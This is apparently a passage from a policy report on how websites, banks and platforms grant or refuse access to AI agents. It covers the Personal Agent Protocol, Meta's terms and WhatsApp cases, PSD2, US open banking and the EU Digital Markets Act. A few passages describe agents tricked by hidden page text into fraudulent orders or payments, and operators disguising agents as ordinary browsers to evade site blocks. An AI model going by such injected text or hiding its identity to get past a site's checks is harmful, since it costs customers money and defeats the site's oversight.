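In October 2026, Meta, Walmart and others began work on a shared standard that might solve this problem. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced it on 6 October as the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Shopify and Stripe are among the founding partners.

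Under the Personal Agent Protocol, a participating company publishes a file, poppy.json, that lists how an agent can connect and what kinds of access it can request. The user signs in on the company's own page and chooses what to allow. Either the user or the company can later revoke the agent's access. The protocol's website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user signs in, and requires the user's approval for a booking.

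The first draft of Poppy let customers choose only between read-only and write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. Version 1.0 came out on 13 November. In its sample file, a company can offer access to orders and saved addresses separately and mark changes to an order as irreversible.

Announced adoption is impressive for a standard five weeks old. Version 1.0 is enabled for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a page of announcements by the company's co-founder. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, adds that Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits, and that more than 100 companies have joined as design partners.

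Park also found that on 17 November, three Shopify stores and Mercury, which offers business and personal banking, were still publishing files in version 0.4. The two versions are incompatible, so an agent built only for version 1.0 couldn't have used those files. Four sites are a tiny sample, and the fix is presumably easy. But "every merchant" refers to merchants with published files, and there seem to be no figures for purchases agents have completed this way.

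The three companies that Sierra presented as early users were also at different stages. Mercury lets customers' agents check balances and request transfers, which it sends only after the account's usual approval process. Customers of the largest US banks cannot have an agent request transfers. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, but was still working on letting customers complete a purchase within the chat. Synchrony, a lender, was only exploring what it might do.

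Signed approvals, which would let a company verify that the user agreed to a purchase, are planned but not yet available. For now, a company has to trust the agent or ask the user directly. Companies may also let an agent log in with the user's email and password, which carries the same risk that banks have spent years trying to remove.

Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, notes that Stripe and Shopify were already backing a rival to Poppy run by Visa, though Visa has since become a Poppy partner too. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) predicts that some of the overlapping protocols will merge or fall out of use. Several rival AI companies are working on common protocols, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). Until they succeed, an operator may have to support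 several protocols, which would be a serious expense for a small developer, though only a nuisance for Meta.

### Meta's terms for other companies' websites

Meta has also tried to get access through its own terms of use. Pachal (2026), in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents*, describes an October update that let Meta use automated tools on websites "associated with" a business account and use what it collected to develop and train its products. Many publishers have such accounts, so they would have licensed their sites to Meta by continuing to use its business tools.

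After legal experts warned publishers, Meta removed the word "train" within a day and limited the use of the content to its advertising and business products. It said the clause wasn't about scraping news sites. Pachal thinks the purpose was probably mundane, since software that writes an advertisement for a business needs to read that business's website.

Publishers' groups in Europe and the United States still demanded a pause and complained to regulators. The revised wording permitted mass scraping, according to the legal experts, and a publisher's only way to opt out was to give up Meta's business tools. Another clause let Meta create "test credentials". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said this would let Meta sign up as a fake user to get past registration walls. Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, then postponed the terms until it finishes consulting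 publishers.

The publishers had good reason to object even if Meta meant no harm, because accepting these terms would make it much harder for them to argue later that Meta's bots lacked permission. Under Poppy, a company decides separately what to open to agents, whereas these terms bundled the permission with a service that many publishers can't easily give up.

### Whether honest agents will identify themselves

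Schemes that depend on identification all assume that an honest operator will identify its agent if doing so gains the agent access. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests although no law requires it. Bank-data firms stopped using customers' passwords once banks offered them a more reliable connection. Shopify makes the reward explicit by letting only agents with a token place the final order.

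Many other sites, including Amazon's, refuse agents that identify themselves. In the merchant census, visitors that identified themselves couldn't read 29.2% of retail home pages.

A rough calculation shows how large the reward has to be. Suppose that a successful visit is worth *V* to the operator, that official access adds *B* after any fees, and that an agent posing as Chrome would get into 95% of shops, which is a guess. Declaring the agent pays if

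$$0.708 \times (V + B) > 0.95 \times V, \text{ or } B > 0.34V$$

Declaring itself would benefit an agent only if official access made each successful visit about a third more valuable than a disguised one. A reliable checkout might add that much value for an agent that buys things. An agent that only compares prices gains much less, since it sees the same price either way. The required gain is smaller if a disguised agent risks a lawsuit or the loss of its user's account, and no gain is required if shops admit declared agents as often as disguised ones.

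An operator can also treat sites differently, registering with Shopify but posing as Chrome on sites that refuse agents. Identified traffic could then grow quickly without disguised traffic falling on the sites that most want to stop it. To test the claim properly, somebody would have to track the same operators' signed and disguised visits before and after a site opened an official route. Nobody seems to have done this.

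The claim does not cover hostile operators. A site that admits identified agents can at least focus its detection on the rest, as Marro and colleagues suggest. The rest will still include agents run by honest operators who saw no benefit in signing up.

### The risk of being easier to exclude or charge

The main objection to identification is that it lets sites exclude agents more precisely and bill their operators. Its benefits can also shrink after an operator has identified itself, as Cloudflare's recent changes show. Chowdhury reports that "Verified" status with Cloudflare no longer gets a bot in by default, and that Cloudflare can withdraw the status if the bot misuses content. Cloudflare's defaults matter a great deal because more than a fifth of the web uses it. Since 15 September, those defaults have blocked agents from pages with advertisements on new sites.

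Poppy lets each company decide which personal agents to allow, so a retailer could admit Muse and refuse a smaller rival. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects the money to go to whoever sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. He also asks whether an uncertified agent will still be able to reach a business. Srinivasan, who favours verifiable identity, warns that a few identity providers could become a cartel.

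One reply is that sites can already refuse agents, but do so clumsily. A site that can't tell operators apart blocks all of them, along with some human customers. Signatures let it refuse one operator and still admit the others. This is a strong answer to accidental blocking, but it doesn't help an operator the site has decided to keep out.

Supporters also point out that the standards are open. Anyone can publish a key without asking Cloudflare or OpenAI, and Shopify has dropped its approval process. But sites don't have to accept a published key. Srinivasan therefore wants simpler registration and exemptions for small developers, and wants competition authorities to watch how platforms use these tools.

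Srinivasan also suggests identities based on cryptocurrency wallets, which no single company controls. An agent could show, for example, that it had completed 10,000 transactions without a violation. This would help established agents more than new ones. A new wallet costs almost nothing, so an operator with a bad history can start again with another one, and a site has little reason to trust a wallet without a history.

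Srinivasan argued in January 2026 that a required credential could count as a gate under Van Buren, which would make it easier to sue an operator that evaded it. But ordinary customers have no signature, so a shop can't demand one from every visitor to its public pages. The August ruling in Perplexity's favour also gives makers of local agents a new reason not to sign. An operator whose servers sign every request its agent makes might find it harder to argue that only the user accessed the site.

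## Laws that require platforms to grant access

A site's owner can still refuse access to an agent that identifies itself. In banking, and on a few of the largest technology platforms, the law sometimes requires the owner to grant access.

### Bank accounts in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, gives bank customers the right to use outside services both to read their account data and to make payments. Account information services read balances and transactions, and payment initiation services instruct the bank to send money. The bank has to deal with both even if it has no contract with them.

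Only companies that a national regulator has authorised or registered can use this right on a customer's behalf. The company identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate, and the customer must consent explicitly. For an online payment, the bank normally also verifies the customer's identity in two ways, such as by phone and fingerprint, and the approval covers only one amount and one payee.

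When an agent buys a €60 sweater this way, the customer's banking app asks them to approve a €60 payment to the shop. If hidden text on the product page has tricked the agent into ordering ten sweaters, the app shows €600, and an attentive customer refuses. The check wouldn't catch an order for the wrong colour. Banks may also skip it for small payments and for payees the customer has marked as trusted.

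PSD2 doesn't mention AI agents, but nothing in it excludes a licensed company whose service runs on a language model. Meta could apply for a licence or work through a company that has one. Somebody running an open-source agent at home couldn't connect directly, and neither could the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues want people to run on their own hardware.

Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU and also made its nine largest banks build a common API. Open Banking Limited, which oversees that system, counted more than 15 million users in July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was not fully satisfied when it reviewed PSD2 in 2023, because outside services still complained about obstacles in the banks' interfaces. Nobody seems to have published how many of the connections to these interfaces belong to AI agents.

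### The unfinished American rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires banks to give consumers their own data in electronic form. The Act's definition of a consumer includes an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress used "agent" in its older legal sense of a person or company with authority to act for someone else, rather than to mean AI software.

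Rules issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in October 2024 required a company seeking a customer's data to explain what it would collect and why, get the customer's signature, and take only what its service reasonably needed. The permission expired after a year unless the customer renewed it. An agent's operator could have qualified for access by meeting these terms.

The American rule mostly covered reading account data. Banks had to share transactions, balances and the account details needed to set up a payment, but they didn't have to carry out a transfer at an agent's request. In autumn 2026, the largest US banks' position was to let authorised services read balances but refuse agents that move money, which would probably have satisfied the rule.

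The CFPB has never enforced the rule. Banks sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it while it reconsidered. *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal in early August 2026. No replacement appears to have taken effect since. American customers therefore have a formal right, but their banks decide most of what it allows in practice.

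The main dispute now is over what banks may charge for access. The 2024 rule forbade them to charge at all, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reports that the bureau was moving to lift that ban. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees the new rule allowed. WhatsApp's treatment of AI chatbots showed that a right of access can be worth very little when there is no limit on the price.

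### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia on WhatsApp. The assistants connected through WhatsApp's API for businesses. On 15 October 2025, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the API's terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants. According to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), the ban took effect on 15 January and only Meta's own assistant remained.

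These assistants answered people who wrote to them but couldn't read a user's other chats or write to the user's friends. The dispute is therefore more about AI companies' access to customers than about an agent's access to an account. It is still the clearest test so far of whether competition law will override access terms that exclude AI.

In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission's theory of harm starts from Meta's apparent dominance in consumer messaging. Meta had built an API for other companies, let AI assistants use it and then shut them out. Because the market for assistants is young, rivals that lost such a large channel to customers might never recover, even if Meta eventually lost the case.

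Meta's withdrawal of access mattered because authorities can establish an abuse more easily when a company takes back access it had already given, according to *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. A dominant company that has never given rivals access generally has to do so only if they can't compete without it.

### A fee that worked like a ban

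On 4 March 2026, Meta let the assistants return for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban. In Brazil, where competition officials had also intervened, Meta set the price at $0.0625 per message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*. An assistant that sent one user 20 replies a day would owe

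$$20 \times 30 \times \$0.0625 = \$37.50\text{ a month}$$

Anthropic's cheapest paid plan costs $20 a month, and many people use assistants for free. At those prices, a company would lose money on its heaviest users.

On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. Breaking the order could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, this was only the second time the Commission had used its power to issue such orders since gaining it in 2004.

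Meta objected that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection is partly fair, since other businesses still pay for certain messages. But Ribera, the EU's competition chief, was only asking Meta to return to terms it had chosen itself.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the appeal yet. Steptoe mentions a 2001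 precedent that is unpromising for the Commission, in which the court suspended a similar order within months.

The order lasts until the investigation finishes or until June 2029, whichever comes first. EU investigations of this kind take almost four years on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*. This one opened in December 2025, so at that pace it would finish in late 2029, several months after the order expires.

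### The same dispute in Brazil and Italy

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, moved faster. Luzia and another assistant company, Zapia, complained to it in November 2025. CADE's investigators suspended Meta's new terms on 12 January, three days before the global ban began, and its tribunal upheld the suspension on 4 March. Meta then announced the per-message fee, and CADE responded that Meta had to restore access without additional charges. According to a court summary published by CADE, a federal judge also rejected Meta's challenge, reasoning that a ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp.

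Italy's competition authority added the WhatsApp terms to an existing case against Meta in November 2025 and then imposed its own interim measures. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* connects the case to the 2025 Android Auto judgment, which concerned Google's refusal to admit an app to its software for cars. The EU's highest court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access to another company can be an abuse even if that company could survive without the platform.

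Steptoe, by contrast, expects the final WhatsApp decision to depend on whether the API is indispensable to assistants. If the Android Auto reasoning applies, the Commission won't have to prove that it is. Meta's chances depend heavily on which test applies, because assistants can also reach users through their own apps and websites.

None of the authorities has published how many people returned to rival assistants on WhatsApp. The cases show that a regulator can reverse an exclusion within months, but they don't yet show whether the reversal changed which assistant people use.

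### What the Digital Markets Act opens

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on the largest platform companies, known as gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Steptoe suggests that the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta because none of these duties covered the case. For example, the DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, but not to admit AI assistants to its business API.

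Article 6(9) of the DMA, on data portability, requires a gatekeeper to give users, and anyone they authorise, free and continuous access to the data their activity generates. Since the DMA covers Amazon's marketplace, a European customer could have their order history sent to an agent's operator. The agent would then know which printer ink the customer buys, but Article 6(9) doesn't require Amazon to accept an order from the agent.

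Article 6(7), on interoperability, requires a company that controls an operating system to let outside services use the same features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what this means for AI assistants on Android phones, where Google's assistant Gemini had almost exclusive use of many features. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open free of charge.

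Structured integration and screen automation both let an assistant act in other apps. With structured integration, the assistant can request only the tasks that an app's developer has made available, such as sending a message. With screen automation, the assistant operates the app in a separate virtual window by imitating the user. The Commission's example is an assistant that opens a shopping list and orders each item from a supermarket's app.

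The decision imposes this duty on Google and doesn't require the supermarket to serve agents if its terms forbid them. But the agent will be working on the customer's own phone, where platforms have the most trouble recognising it. Europe is making this kind of agent easier to build but hasn't settled whether the apps it visits have to accept it.

Google has until August 2027 to make most of these changes, so there are no results yet.

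### Proposed rights to an agent of one's choice

The Android decision is the closest thing in 2026 to an official right to choose one's own agent, although it works by imposing a duty on one company. No legislature appears to have enacted a general right of this kind by December. The delegation right that Zhang and Xu describe remains an academic proposal.

In 2019, before language models could use websites, US senators introduced the ACCESS Act. The bill would have let users of large communications platforms appoint an outside agent to manage their posts, contacts and settings. The agent would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. A platform could have refused agents that failed to register or that repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity. The bill never passed, but its division of responsibility is sensible. A regulator would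 have decided who could apply, and a platform would have needed a record of bad conduct to exclude a registered agent. Requiring repeated misconduct would be hard to defend for a bank, though, because one transfer can empty an account.

### Who has to justify a refusal

All of these laws leave some room to refuse on security grounds, but they differ on who must make the case.

| Law | Grounds for refusal | Who must justify it |
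|---|---|---|
| PSD2 | Evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access by that provider | The bank, to its regulator |
| US rule of 2024, never enforced | A specific risk, with the same standard for everyone | The bank, in a written record |
| DMA, five sensitive Android features | No certificate, or evidence of serious and immediate harm | The assistant's maker to get in, Google to suspend it |
| EU competition law | An objective reason, such as the platform's security | The dominant company, once the authority has shown a likely abuse |

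Unlike the other rules, the Android rules let Google require a certificate for five features, including screen automation. An assistant's maker must obtain the certificate before getting access. Google or an independent certifier has four weeks to decide on an application. One condition is that the assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this condition as impossible for a regulator to test in the way it could test an API. Google also approves the certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals.

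*Keeping the Gate* finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which said that a gatekeeper can't exclude outsiders just because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify trust. The Commission also read the DMA as protecting the integrity of the operating system, with no separate exception for security in general. The article suggests that the Commission probably sees agents as riskier than the headphones and watches in the Apple case. That seems a good reason to treat agents differently, but it doesn't explain why Google, which owns Gemini, should run the test.

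Meta's defence in Brazil shows why the burden of proof matters. Meta said that AI chatbots sent far more messages than ordinary businesses and had caused system failures at least three times, according to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move*. If that is true, Meta had a real problem, but it would have to explain why a rate limit wouldn't have been enough only if the law required it to justify refusing access.

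### Choice against safety

The argument that access duties trade safety for choice runs roughly as follows:

- People benefit from being able to choose their own agent.
- That choice means little if platforms can refuse every agent but their own.
- Refusal is also one of the few ways a platform can stop a dangerous agent.
- A duty to admit agents therefore protects choice and makes platforms less safe.

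People benefit from having a choice, but less when they can't judge the options. Very few customers can tell which of two agents is more likely to obey instructions hidden in a web page, so some form of licensing or certification seems worthwhile.

Whether refusal defeats that choice depends on the alternatives, since trying another shop is much easier than moving to another bank.

Refusing access also protects less than it appears to, because hostile operators don't ask for permission. It does help when someone hijacks a reputable company's agent.

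The conclusion goes too far, because these laws still let a platform refuse an agent for a demonstrated reason. At least under the banking rules, however, the platform can no longer refuse everyone as a precaution. Waiting for evidence does little harm when the risk is spam or heavy traffic, but with a large transfer, the platform may have no evidence until the customer has lost their savings.

### A bank that blocks agents after fraud

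Suppose a European bank discovers that planted text has tricked one company's agent into making 30 fraudulent payments, each small enough to skip the approval check. PSD2 allows the bank to cut off that company's access. The bank must tell the affected customers and its regulator why, and restore access once the reason no longer applies.

A second company's agent may run on the same model and be manipulated by the same text. The bank can't easily refuse access to that agent, because PSD2 requires evidence about that particular company. The drafters had dishonest or careless companies in mind, not a weakness that many honest ones share. PSD2 allows banks to exempt small payments from the approval check but doesn't require them to, so the bank's better option is to stop using the exemption. Every customer would then have to approve small payments, but nobody would lose the right to use an agent.

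PSD2 also requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment immediately and recover the money later from the outside company if that company was at fault. So the bank initially bears the loss caused by an agent it had to admit. The drafters had little reason to consider whether a payment is unauthorised when the customer authorised the agent but not the purchase.

An American bank in the same position can block every agent, before or after any fraud. If the 2024 rule had applied, the bank would have needed a specific risk to stop agents from reading accounts, but it could still have refused all their transfers. Being able to refuse transfers puts the bank in a fairly good position to prevent theft, but it leaves customers without the right to make transfers through an agent, which is the more useful half of the European right.

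### A shop that admits only its own assistant

A large shop that lets its own AI assistant make purchases but refuses all others faces almost none of these duties. PSD2 covers only the payment. The DMA's interoperability article covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so it doesn't apply to a shop's checkout. Competition law could still apply, but only if the shop is dominant.

Even a dominant shop would be in a stronger position than Meta if it had never admitted outside agents. Meta lost ground in the WhatsApp cases largely because it had opened the API and then closed it. A shop that has never admitted agents can argue that it is refusing to grant access rather than withdrawing it, and that agents can buy sweaters elsewhere. The law thus gives a cautious shop a reason never to open its checkout to agents, although the new protocols for identified agents depend on shops doing so.

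Under the reasoning in the Apple decision, the shop couldn't justify the refusal by a general distrust of outside agents. It would need evidence that they cause more fraud or mistaken orders. A trial with a low spending cap could produce that evidence, but if the results were bad, the shop would then be withdrawing access it had already granted.
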